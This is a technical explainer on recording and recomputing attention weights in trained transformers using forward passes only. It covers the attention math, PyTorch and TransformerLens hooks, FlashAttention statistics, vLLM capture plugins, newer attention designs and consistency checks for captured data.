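# Measuring attention inside a trained transformer using forward passes only

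## What attention computes and what can be measured with the weights frozen

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary) and produces, at each position, a score for every token that could come next. Almost all large language models are transformers. Their distinguishing operation is attention, in which the network computes at each position how much to draw on each earlier position and mixes in information accordingly. These amounts, called attention weights, are numbers between 0 and 1. Researchers with access to a model's internals can record them while the model runs, or change them and observe the effect on the output. Both methods work without further training and need only forward passes, each of which is one run of the model from input tokens to next-token scores.

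*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and printed attention patterns that seemed to follow sentence structure. Others drew similar pictures for BERT, an early transformer language model. Critics soon objected that a large weight need not mean a large influence on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces that dispute to 2019 and likens it to earlier arguments over saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that a prediction supposedly rests on. Because of this dispute, a reading (any number obtained from a model's internals) needs to be checked against stronger evidence than a plausible picture.

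### From tokens to next-token scores

The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. This vector starts a running total at the token's position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention block followed by a small feed-forward network, or MLP, and each of these takes the stream as input and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

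The MLP processes each position separately, and only attention carries information between positions. In most language models attention is causal, meaning that each position can use only itself and earlier positions. An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own query, key, value and output projections. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of length 64, in a stream of width 512.

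### The attention calculation

Write $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$, after the normalisation that most models apply on the way into the block. A head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query $q_j = x_jW_Q$, a key $k_j = x_jW_K$ and a value $v_j = x_jW_V$. The score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The division keeps scores in a workable range. If the components of $q$ and $k$ were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, so with $d = 64$ a typical score would be around 8 in size instead of around 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size would push the softmax into regions where gradients almost vanish. That is a worry about training, but the division stays in the trained model, and anyone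 who recomputes a score has to include it.

The softmax turns the scores of one position into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}.$$

To enforce causality, the model sets the scores of all later positions to $-\infty$ before the softmax, so their weights are 0. The head outputs the weighted sum of the values, $y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$.

In the usual presentation, the layer joins the results of all $H$ heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one output matrix $W_O$. Cutting $W_O$ into blocks, one per head, gives the same answer in a more useful form:

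$$o_i = [y_i^{(1)}, \dots, y_i^{(H)}]\,W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} y_i^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\, \tilde v_j^{(h)}, \qquad \tilde v_j^{(h)} = x_j W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}.$$

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, call $\tilde v_j^{(h)}$ the projected value vector, which is what head $h$ would write to the residual stream if it attended only to token $j$. An attention layer therefore adds to each position the sum, over heads and tokens, of attention weight times projected value vector. This sum is exact, except that in models with constant bias terms, those must be added too.

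A small example makes this concrete. Take one head at the third position of a text, in a model whose residual stream has just two dimensions. Its scores for the three tokens, already divided by $\sqrt{d}$, are $\ln 7$, $\ln 2$ and 0. The exponentials are 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Let the projected value vectors be $(-0.2, 0.1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The head's output is then

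$$0.7\,(-0.2,\ 0.1) + 0.2\,(2,\ 0) + 0.1\,(1,\ 1) = (0.36,\ 0.17).$$

The weights on the three tokens would have had to add up to 1 even if none of the tokens had been useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this constraint as a widely discussed explanation of the attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives much attention although it carries little content. Some newer models relax the constraint with a learned sink, a trained parameter that takes a share of the attention without belonging to any token, so the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1. In the experiments in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the learned sink absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design does not use a learned sink.

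### Where a head attends and what it moves

Elhage and colleagues regroup the same arithmetic. Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot product, so the scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$. The value and output matrices similarly combine into $W_VW_O$. The query-key part of a head determines which positions it takes information from, and the output-value part determines what information it takes and how that information enters the residual stream at the destination.

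"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" separates computing attention patterns from using them, and illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the model is run twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, the matrix of its attention weights on that input, with one row per query position. The second run forces each head to use its recorded pattern regardless of its queries and keys. In a model with only attention layers, and leaving normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Such a model is normally nonlinear only because its attention weights depend on the input, through the products of queries and keys and then the softmax. Freezing the patterns makes the attention weights constant, which leaves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. A full language model also has MLPs, which stay nonlinear,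 so freezing the patterns linearises only the attention layers.

Heads can depend on one another even when the two parts of each head are analyzed separately. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, it relied on a head in the previous layer that had copied information about each token one position forward. The induction head's attention pattern shows where it attended but does not show this dependence. Explaining why a head attends where it does takes further work. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, explains attention patterns through interactions between features of the text that the model represents.

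### What "without gradient updates" covers

Training repeats two steps. A backward pass computes the gradient, which is how the model's error would change with each weight, and an update then shifts the weights to reduce the error. In the strict sense, measurement without gradient updates means keeping the weights fixed and running no backward pass.

Three techniques fall outside this definition. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so any later measurement describes a different model. A trained probe leaves the weights unchanged but fits a new classifier to the model's recorded activations, for example to predict from one layer whether the model will refuse a request. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful probe shows that the information can be decoded at that layer, which is a weaker claim than that the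 layer computes the refusal. Gradient-based attribution keeps the weights frozen and trains nothing, but it runs a backward pass to estimate how sensitive the output is to the inputs. Elhage and colleagues suspect that it can miss important tokens, because when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax saturates and the gradient on the key shrinks towards zero, so a token that was crucial for directing the attention receives almost no attribution.

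Forward passes alone still allow fairly elaborate analysis. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces the credit for a prediction from the output back to the input tokens using a single forward pass. The procedure works backwards through the layers, dividing recorded numbers in proportion to what each component supplied, and computes no gradients.

### Recording and intervening

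Researchers usually access a model's intermediate values through hooks, which are functions attached to points in the model that read or replace whatever passes through. When researchers record, they copy some of these values and leave the model's output unchanged. This is not always easy, since the fast GPU code for attention never stores the full attention pattern. When they intervene, they replace a value, run the rest of the forward pass, and compare the new output with the old one. For example, they might set a head's output to zero or block one position from attending to another.

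Recording activations and replacing them support different claims. Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from causal inference in which observations establish associations and only interventions establish effects. Recording activations over many prompts can show that a pattern is associated with refusals, while replacing them can show that the change alters how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. Even replacement doesn't establish that the refusal mechanism has been found, or that the result would hold for other kinds of prompts.

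Chen and colleagues found that a component can receive high credit on a prompt without being specific to the task. They studied GPT-2 small on a task in which it has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and for which earlier work had already identified the heads responsible. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including prompts without the task, and contributed to the output much as a constant would. The heads known to matter lost most of their credit when the task was removed. Both groups looked important on a single prompt, so telling them apart required comparing prompts with and without the task.

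### Change across layers and across generation steps

One of the two meanings of "internal dynamics" in this field is change across layers within a single forward pass. The residual stream at a position starts as an embedding and ends as a vector that the unembedding can turn into a prediction, and one can follow it from layer to layer. The logit lens, for example, applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there.

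The other is change across generation steps. A language model writes one token at a time, and software splits the work into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first new token. In decoding, it repeatedly takes the newest token as input and produces the next one. Each attention layer stores the keys and values of every token so far in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. According to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the new token's query attends to all the cached keys and values at each decoding step, and each layer then appends one new entry. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes a step as a function $\mathcal{F}_\theta(y_{t-1}, \mathcal{C})$ of the latest token and the cache. The cache $\mathcal{C}$ grows while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed, so only activations change between steps.

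Prefill and decoding produce attention data of different shapes. For a 1,000-token prompt, prefill produces a triangle of 500,500 weights per head. Generating 50 tokens then takes 49 decoding steps, each of which adds one row per head, and the rows grow from 1,001 weights to 1,049. Later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so a row computed during decoding should match the same row from a single pass over the finished text, apart from rounding. A researcher can therefore generate the text first and record the attention weights afterwards.

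Serving software may process a long prompt in chunks, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) describes, so the attention pattern arrives one block of rows at a time. It may also keep the cache for a frequently used opening, such as a standing set of instructions, and skip that part of prefill. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains this practice, called prefix caching. The model then doesn't compute the rows for the shared opening in that run, so a hook can't record them.

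### Three kinds of ground truth

The most exact way to check a reading is to recompute the layer's output from it. If a tool has captured the layer's attention weights and projected value vectors correctly, the weighted sum of those vectors must equal the vector that the layer added to the residual stream, to within rounding. In the three-token example, a tool that mixed up the order of the weights would get a sum other than $(0.36, 0.17)$, which would reveal the mistake. In a long text there can be far more tokens than dimensions, so different sets of weights could in principle give the same sum, but a faulty capture is unlikely to produce such a set by accident. A matching sum doesn't show that the head matters, because later layers may not use what it wrote.

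Researchers can check a measurement by testing it on a transformer whose algorithm is already known. They start from a program, construct a transformer whose weights carry it out, and see whether the measurement recovers the program's steps. Lindner and colleagues built a tool that compiles programs into transformers, as Elhage and colleagues note in a later addition to their article. If a measurement fails on such a model, the complexity of large networks can't explain the failure. Success is less conclusive, because training may produce messier solutions than a programmer would write, with one task spread across several heads.

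The effect of an intervention is the only kind of ground truth that directly concerns the behaviour of an ordinary trained model. If blocking a head changes the output, then the head was having an effect on those prompts and under that form of blocking. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that scores for how well a group of components accounts for a behaviour depend on the method of ablation, meaning how the other components are removed or replaced. In the same year, Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing part of an activation can produce an apparent effect through a normally dormant pathway. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites both findings as reasons to doubt simple estimates. The absence of an effect is also hard to interpret, since another head may be doing the same job.

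Researchers also often test a reading against labelled outcomes, for instance by checking whether an attention score is higher when the model's answer is correct. This is a weaker check than the other three because the labels describe the result, not the computation that produced it. Suppose that long prompts both spread attention thinly and contain harder questions. A measure of spread would then predict errors even if the spread had no part in causing them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) separate causal from correlational evidence when they grade their support for the claim that induction heads let models use patterns in the preceding text. They rate the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, where they could run ablations, but no better than medium for large ones, where it was mainly correlational. Comparing against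 labels is also a poor way to catch a faulty capture, because a tool that reads the wrong layer can still produce a number that correlates with correct answers.

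## Capturing attention while the model runs

A few lines of code can record an attention pattern if the software computes the whole pattern and keeps it in memory. Engines that serve large models generally don't keep it, because storing it takes too much memory and time. Researchers using these engines usually save the queries and keys instead, then recompute the attention weights they need.

### Where a hook can sit

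In PyTorch, the library behind most open models, a model consists of nested modules, such as a layer, its attention block, and the projections inside that block. A researcher registers a hook on one module, and PyTorch calls the hook with the module's output each time the module runs. The run continues with the original output unless the hook returns an array of the same shape to replace it. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that ordinary PyTorch hooks reach only the inputs and outputs of modules, so they miss anything computed partway through a module.

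TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying transformers, places extra modules called hook points inside the attention block. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, each one passes its input through unchanged and exists only so that a hook can attach to it. Each has a name, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` for the point that holds the head outputs of layer 5 before the output matrix mixes them. A researcher can save the values at every hook point in one run or use a filter to keep only some. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists separate points for the scores before the softmax and the attention pattern after it.

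The table lists the main positions to record from and the space each recording takes for one layer. The sizes are for a model with 32 heads of size 128, 8 key-value heads and a residual stream of width 4,096, running on a text of 8,192 tokens, with each recorded number taking 2 bytes.

| Position of the hook | What it records | Size per layer | Available with a fused kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | queries and keys | 84 MB | yes |
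| Before the softmax | scores | 4.3 GB | no |
| After the softmax | attention weights | 4.3 GB | no |
| Head outputs, before mixing | one vector per head and position | 67 MB | yes |
| Block output | one vector per position | 67 MB | yes |

Each step of the calculation discards information. The softmax computes the weights from the scores, but adding 5 to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores can be recovered from the weights. A head's output is a mixture that doesn't show which tokens went into it, and the block output no longer separates the heads.

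Recording can also change the model's output slightly. Yu and colleagues compared runs of a small Qwen3 model with and without hooks. Most hooks left the output identical to the last bit, but hooks on the queries and keys changed it when the model ran in a 16-bit format, though not in 32-bit. A hook forces the software to write a value to memory, which can round a number that the optimized code would have kept at higher precision.

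### Why fused kernels leave no pattern to read

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. The GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip, and moving numbers between them takes time. Standard attention writes the scores and weights to main memory and reads them back. A fused kernel does the whole calculation and writes only the result to main memory. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the documentation of a widely used model library, says that all the library's attention implementations perform the same computation, and that the basic one scales poorly because it builds the full attention matrix in memory.

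FlashAttention, the best-known fused kernel, works through the keys in blocks. For each query it keeps the largest score so far ($m$), a running sum ($\ell$) of $e^{s-m}$ over the scores $s$, and a running sum of the values weighted by the same exponentials. When a new block contains a larger score, the kernel updates $m$ and rescales both sums to match. After the last block, it divides the weighted sum of values by $\ell$ to get the head's output.

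In the earlier example, the three scores were $\ln 7$, $\ln 2$ and 0. If the first two tokens form one block and the third forms another, then after the first block $m = \ln 7$ and $\ell = 1 + 2/7 = 9/7$, and the provisional weights are 7/9 and 2/9. The second block adds $1/7$, so $\ell$ becomes $10/7$ and the weights on the first two tokens fall to 0.7 and 0.2. By then the kernel has already added the first block's contribution to the output and discarded its exponentials. A hook cannot copy the three final weights because they are never in memory together.

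The kernel does store one useful number per query, the logarithm of the summed exponentials, $\mathrm{LSE}_i = m + \ln \ell$. In the example it is $\ln 10$. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, use it to recover any single weight from one query and one key:

$$\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij} - \mathrm{LSE}_i}.$$

For the first token this gives $e^{\ln 7 - \ln 10} = 0.7$, without any need to recompute the other two scores.

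*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that kernels of this type are the default in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source engines for running language models. The simplest remedy is to switch them off. Hugging Face users can choose standard attention when they load a model, and it works well enough for short texts. A compromise is to use standard attention only in the layers of interest. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, a 2026 paper on models that reason about images, used it in the layers where text attends to the image and used FlashAttention in the text-only layers.

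### What it takes to store attention

For the model above, with 32 layers, the complete set of attention patterns takes

$$32 \times 32 \times 8192^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 137 \text{ GB}.$$

The NVIDIA H100 GPU that Yu and colleagues used has 80 GB of memory, which must also hold the model's weights. About half of each causal pattern is zeros for later tokens, and leaving those out brings the total to 69 GB, which is still impractical. The last query row alone, which holds the attention used directly to predict the next token, takes $32 \times 32 \times 8192 \times 2$ bytes, or about 17 MB.

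Saving the queries and keys takes far less space than saving the patterns. The model has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key-value heads, because each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. The total is

$$32 \times (32 + 8) \times 128 \times 8192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.7 \text{ GB}.$$

Doubling the length of the text doubles the size of the queries and keys but quadruples the size of the patterns. For this model, queries and keys take less space than full patterns for any text longer than 160 tokens. The engine already holds the keys in its key-value cache, so a tool that reads them from there has to save only the queries. The queries for the last position take about 0.26 MB across all layers and heads.

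### Recomputing chosen rows from queries and keys

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) applied this remedy to a model that controls a robot from camera images. The fused kernel ran as usual while the software saved the inputs of one layer. After the run, the software recomputed the queries and keys from those inputs and used them to compute the attention from the robot's actions to the image. This last step took one small matrix multiplication and a softmax, which is negligible computation next to the full run. The steps for language models in general are as follows.

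1. Obtain the queries and keys, either by saving them directly or by applying the layer's normalisation and projection matrices to its saved input. Some models also normalise each query and key vector, and the recomputation has to include that step.
2. Apply the position encoding. Most current models use rotary embeddings, which rotate pairs of components by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that the dot product depends on the distance between two tokens. Vectors saved before the rotation need it at their original positions in the text. Vectors saved afterwards must not go through it again.
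3. Match each query head to its key head. With 32 query heads and 8 key heads, query heads 0 to 3 normally use key head 0, heads 4 to 7 use key head 1, and so on.
4. Take the dot products and multiply by the model's scale $\tau$. This is usually $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.088 for a head size of 128, but some models set another value. Models with ALiBi, an older position scheme, add a distance penalty to the score, and TransformerLens adds it before scaling in its code for one group of these models, so the order matters.
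5. Apply the score cap if the model has one. Gemma 2, for example, replaces each score $s$ with $50\tanh(s/50)$, which turns a score of 30 into about 26.9.
6. Mask every position that the query could not use, including later tokens and padding. A forgotten mask is easy to miss, because the rows still add up to 1.
7. Add the learned sink, if there is one, to the denominator of the softmax.
8. Compute the softmax over all the keys that the model used, preferably in 32-bit arithmetic.

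Written as one formula, with $c$ for the cap, $b$ for the learned sink's score and $\mathcal{J}_i$ for the positions that query $i$ could use, the result is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{n \in \mathcal{J}_i} e^{s_{in}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\tau\, q_i \cdot k_j}{c}\right).$$

Without a cap, $s_{ij}$ is $\tau\, q_i \cdot k_j$, and without a learned sink the term $e^b$ drops out. If the three-token example had a learned sink with $b = 0$, the denominator would be 11 instead of 10, and the weights on the real tokens would add up to 10/11.

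The last step is easy to get wrong when only part of a row matters. *Your Model Already Knows* takes the softmax over the image tokens alone, which gives each image region's share of the attention on the image. These shares are enough to compare regions, but they aren't the model's attention weights and don't show how much attention the image received in total. In the three-token example, a softmax over just the last two tokens gives 2/3 and 1/3, while their true weights are 0.2 and 0.1. Using the stored LSE avoids this problem because it already accounts for the keys left out of the softmax.

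When the engine reuses a cached prefix, the cache still holds the prefix's keys, so the attention rows recomputed for later tokens can be complete. Recomputing the prefix's own rows requires queries saved during an earlier run.

### Extracting weights inside the kernel

Recomputing scores during generation repeats work that the fused kernel has just done. Blum and colleagues modified the kernel to export the large weights as it runs. Their version, FlashInspect, keeps every token whose provisional weight reaches a given threshold. A token's provisional weight can only fall as the kernel processes more keys, so the kernel never drops a token whose final weight is above the threshold. A short second step computes the final weights and removes the tokens that have fallen below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.21, the kernel would first keep the second token of the example, whose provisional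 weight is 2/9, and the second step would remove it because its final weight is 0.2.

Because the weights in a row add up to at most 1, no more than 100 tokens per row can have a weight of 0.01 or above. Keeping only those weights makes the output small for texts of any length, but it hides how a head spreads its remaining attention over many tokens. Blum and colleagues call attention weights "attention scores", a term that TransformerLens uses for the numbers before the softmax.

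Researchers often need only a summary of each row, and Volodichev and colleagues sort these summaries by the extra work they require. The total weight on the prompt needs no extra scores, since the kernel can keep a second running sum over prompt tokens only and divide it by $\ell$ at the end. The weight on one known position, such as the previous token, takes one extra dot product per row. The total attention that a token receives from all later positions takes more work because it adds up weights from different rows. A row's final weights are available only after the kernel processes the row's last block, so a second kernel has to go through all the scores again.

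These summaries can be more accurate than ones computed from a stored pattern. Volodichev and colleagues checked both against 64-bit arithmetic and found that their kernel's errors were roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. This is because the kernel sums 32-bit numbers, while the standard method first rounds every weight to 16 bits.

Glassbox, a plugin for vLLM, avoids computing the full attention pattern by using matrix-vector products. vLLM (2026) describes it in a preview draft of a blog post, dated March 2026, that isn't in the website's list of published posts, which runs to June 2026. To multiply the score matrix $S = QK^{\top}$ by a vector $v$, Glassbox computes $Q(K^{\top}v)$. For 8,192 tokens and a head size of 128, that takes about 2 million multiplications, whereas the score matrix has 67 million entries. Glassbox repeats such products to estimate the matrix's leading singular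 values, which it reports as a measure of how concentrated the scores are. This method doesn't apply the causal mask, so the result also reflects pairs in which the key comes after the query.

To measure the weights after the softmax, Glassbox runs a fused kernel with chosen test vectors in place of the values, and the kernel returns the attention pattern multiplied by those vectors. A test vector with a 1 at a single position would return each row's weight on that position, and one with 1s across a passage would return each row's total weight on the passage. A second draft from vLLM also describes a version that computes the softmax in blocks of rows.

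### Tools that run inside a serving engine

Ordinary hooks often fail in an engine such as vLLM, even for values that exist in memory. To save time, the engine records a sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and then replays it with one command. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a replay requires the same operations and memory addresses as the recording. A Python hook runs on the CPU and isn't part of the recording, so it doesn't run during replay. vLLM records these graphs at startup unless the user passes `--enforce-eager`, which allows hooks to run but makes generation slower. The engine also packs tokens from several requests into one array, so a capture tool must track which rows belong to which request.

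The first full version of IBM's plugin vLLM Hook solved the graph problem. As Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *vLLM Hook v1*, the plugin sets aside fixed buffers for each layer and copies the queries and keys as one of the graph's recorded operations. After the run, a separate component recomputes the attention weights from the saved vectors. Runs without graphs can still use ordinary hooks.

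A configuration file specifies what to save. Ko and colleagues' example, for detecting prompt injection in an 8-billion-parameter model, lists 41 heads by layer and number and keeps only the last token's query. This reduces the amount of data saved, but the attention of earlier positions cannot be recovered from it.

Glassbox also plugs into vLLM's attention code. It lets the normal calculation finish, collects the queries, and reads the keys from the cache at set intervals. A user can limit it to certain layers and heads and choose how often it runs, for example every 32 decoding steps. The serving command in the draft turns CUDA graphs off.

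Two other tools for vLLM are more general. DMI-Lib, by Yu and colleagues, copies any value that PyTorch exposes into a GPU buffer and moves it to main memory while the model keeps running. To record the attention pattern, it still needs the model to use standard attention. vLLM-Lens covered only the residual stream when it was announced. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, by Schmitt-Ulms, describes vLLM's built-in extraction feature, which also returns hidden states. In principle, a researcher who has the model's weights can compute a layer's queries and keys, and so its attention pattern, from the residual stream at that layer's input.

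### Measured overheads

The published measurements use different models, text lengths and baselines.

| Source | What the tool did | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Volodichev and colleagues | summaries from every head of Qwen3-8B | 16% of a forward pass at 2,000 tokens, 1.4% at 35,000 |
| Blum and colleagues | FlashInspect on Llama 3.1 8B, 16,000-token prompts | 4.9% more time per token, against 22.7% for recomputing |
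| Blum and colleagues | editing one layer with TransformerLens | 443% more time per token than plain vLLM |
| Yu and colleagues | seven hooks per layer, no attention patterns | 0.4–6.8% with DMI-Lib, 34–60% with PyTorch hooks |
| Yu and colleagues | 325 hooks, including attention patterns | 575–726% with DMI-Lib, 807% with PyTorch hooks |

The last row shows the practical effect of the storage requirements. The connection between the GPU and main memory can't carry full attention patterns as fast as the model produces them, so even an efficient tool slows the model down.

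Overhead measurements for the earlier version of vLLM Hook differ widely. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) reported that a demonstration took 1.060 seconds without attention monitoring and 1.072 seconds with it, an increase of about 1%. Yu and colleagues found that the plugin made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second. Both results can be correct, because Yu and colleagues were saving the hidden states of every layer, while the demonstration read selected heads for a single prompt. For version 1, Ko and colleagues describe the decoding overhead as small but give no figure. The Glassbox drafts leave overhead measurements to future posts. In its developers' tests, vLLM-Lens caused a slowdown of about 20% when saving one layer of the residual stream.

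TransformerLens gives direct access to the attention scores and the attention pattern. It is slower, but that matters little for a study of a few hundred short prompts.

### What newer attention designs change

Many models released in 2025 and 2026 don't use full softmax attention in every layer, so the recomputation has to match what each layer does. With sliding-window attention, a position can use only a fixed number of recent tokens. The mask has to include the window, because a softmax over all earlier keys would give weight to tokens the layer never used. The engine may also have dropped older keys from the cache before a tool can read them.

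Sparse attention, which vLLM supports for DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M3, first selects a limited set of earlier tokens for each query, then computes the softmax over only those tokens. A capture tool therefore has to save the selection along with the queries and keys. If the selection in the three-token example had left out the third token, the true weights would be 7/9, 2/9 and 0, but recomputing over all three tokens would wrongly give 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The zero here means that the selection step excluded the token, so the main attention calculation never compared it with the query.

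Some DeepSeek models compress the keys for all heads into one short vector per token, which they cache along with a separate part for position. The full keys may never exist in memory, because fast kernels can apply each head's key matrix to the query instead of expanding the cached vectors. A researcher can still rebuild the keys from the cached vectors and the model's weights. If a model merges several tokens into one key, however, it computes only one attention weight for the group, and no recomputation can divide that weight among the tokens.

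Linear attention has no softmax at all. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it, the layer keeps a matrix $W$ that stores associations between keys and values, and its output at position $i$ is $W^{(i)}\phi(q_i)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed transformation of queries and keys. In the simplest version, each token adds the product $v_j\,\phi(k_j)^{\top}$ to the matrix. Multiplying this out gives

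$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \big(\phi(k_j) \cdot \phi(q_i)\big)\, v_j.$$

The number in brackets serves as an attention weight, but it can be negative in some versions, and the numbers in a row need not add up to 1. The layer never computes these numbers individually, so a researcher has to reconstruct them from saved vectors.

Practical models add further terms. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) gives matrix forms for variants of two common designs, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. The Mamba-2 form includes a decay factor for every step between two tokens. The Gated DeltaNet form also includes a matrix inverse, so the implicit weight for one pair of tokens depends on the keys of other tokens too. *Differential Mamba* (2025) describes how earlier researchers unrolled Mamba layers into an implicit attention matrix, and how later work extended this to the surrounding normalisation, convolution and gating.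 *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) computed such matrices for simplified Mamba models trained to recall earlier tokens and found that they approximated those of an ideal recall mechanism. The matrices are therefore useful, but thresholds and summaries designed for softmax weights may not work for them.

Large models often mix softmax attention layers with linear layers. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for every softmax layer, and the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H has 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers. In that Nemotron-H model, a tool that records softmax attention would therefore cover just 4 of the 28 layers that move information between positions. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models the softmax layers retrieve information from earlier tokens, while the linear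 layers help build the query that determines what the softmax layers retrieve. The recorded patterns can therefore show which token a head retrieved from, but explaining why requires looking at the linear layers too.

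## Checking the captured numbers against the model's own computation

A capture tool that reads the wrong layer or skips a step still returns numbers between 0 and 1. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures from research on how models refuse requests and represent moral content. Each failure produced a plausible number instead of an error message. Checking captured attention data against the model's own computation catches most such faults.

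### Row sums and masked entries

The simplest test is to add up the attention weights in each row. They should sum to 1, or to 1 minus the sink's share in a model with a learned sink. This test catches a tool that recorded scores instead of weights, or that applied the softmax down the columns. Positions masked from the query should have a weight of exactly 0, and a nonzero weight there means the mask was not applied correctly.

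Weights stored in a 16-bit format won't add up to exactly 1. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps 7 bits after the leading one, so rounding changes a weight by at most one part in 256 and the row sum by at most about 0.004. The addition needs 32-bit arithmetic, because a bfloat16 running total of a thousand weights of 0.001 stops growing at 0.5, where each new weight is too small to change the total.

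*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a library that checks row sums and array shapes whenever it loads a model, and also checks that interventions change the output. Dumas calls these "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees". When an update to Hugging Face's library made Llama and Qwen layers return a plain array instead of a tuple, the checks caught the change on the first day. The change caused bugs in many experiments because code that took the first element of the tuple now got the first text in the batch, with no error.

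### Reproducing the head's output

A row of attention weights can add up to 1 and still be wrong. A better test is to multiply the captured weights by the captured values and compare the result with the head's output, recorded just before the output matrix is applied. This can reveal a wrong scale, a missing score cap, a query head matched to the wrong key head, or weights and values taken from different layers.

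Deliberately leaving out the position encoding is a good way to check that the test can fail. In the earlier three-token example, suppose the head has size 2 and its position encoding rotates vectors by a quarter turn per position. Before rotation, let the third token's query be $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and the three keys be $(-\ln 7, 0)$, $(0, \ln 2)$ and $(0, 1)$. Relative to the query, the encoding turns the first key by half a turn and the second by a quarter turn, which gives the correct scores of $\ln 7$, $\ln 2$ and 0. Without the encoding, the scores are $-\ln 7$, 0 and 0, and the weights are 1/15, 7/15 and 7/15. These weights add up to 1, so the row-sum test passes, but the output is about $(1.39, 0.47)$ instead of $(0.36, 0.17)$, so the output test fails.

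Some apparent errors don't change the scores, such as numbering positions from 1 instead of 0 for both queries and keys. With rotary embeddings, position affects a score only through the distance between the query and the key.

The same test works for a whole layer by adding up the heads' contributions and comparing the total with what the layer added to the residual stream. Models in the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 families need an extra step because they normalise the attention block's output before adding it to the stream. Reblitz-Richardson found that a per-head calculation that skipped this step overshot the true contribution about threefold. A test that set only a minimum for how much of the output the heads account for would have missed this error, so the comparison also needs a maximum.

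### Comparing logits with the hook on and off

Recording should leave the model's predictions unchanged. One can check this by comparing the logits from the same prompt run with and without the recording hook. A difference beyond rounding usually means the hook replaced or edited a value by mistake. According to the TransformerLens documentation, temporary hooks added by hand stay in place until someone removes them. A leftover hook would affect both runs equally, so the run without hooks should use a freshly loaded model.

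If the hook needs standard attention, any difference between its run and an unhooked run on the fused kernel could come from the hook, the change of kernel, or both. A third run, with standard attention and no hook, separates the two effects.

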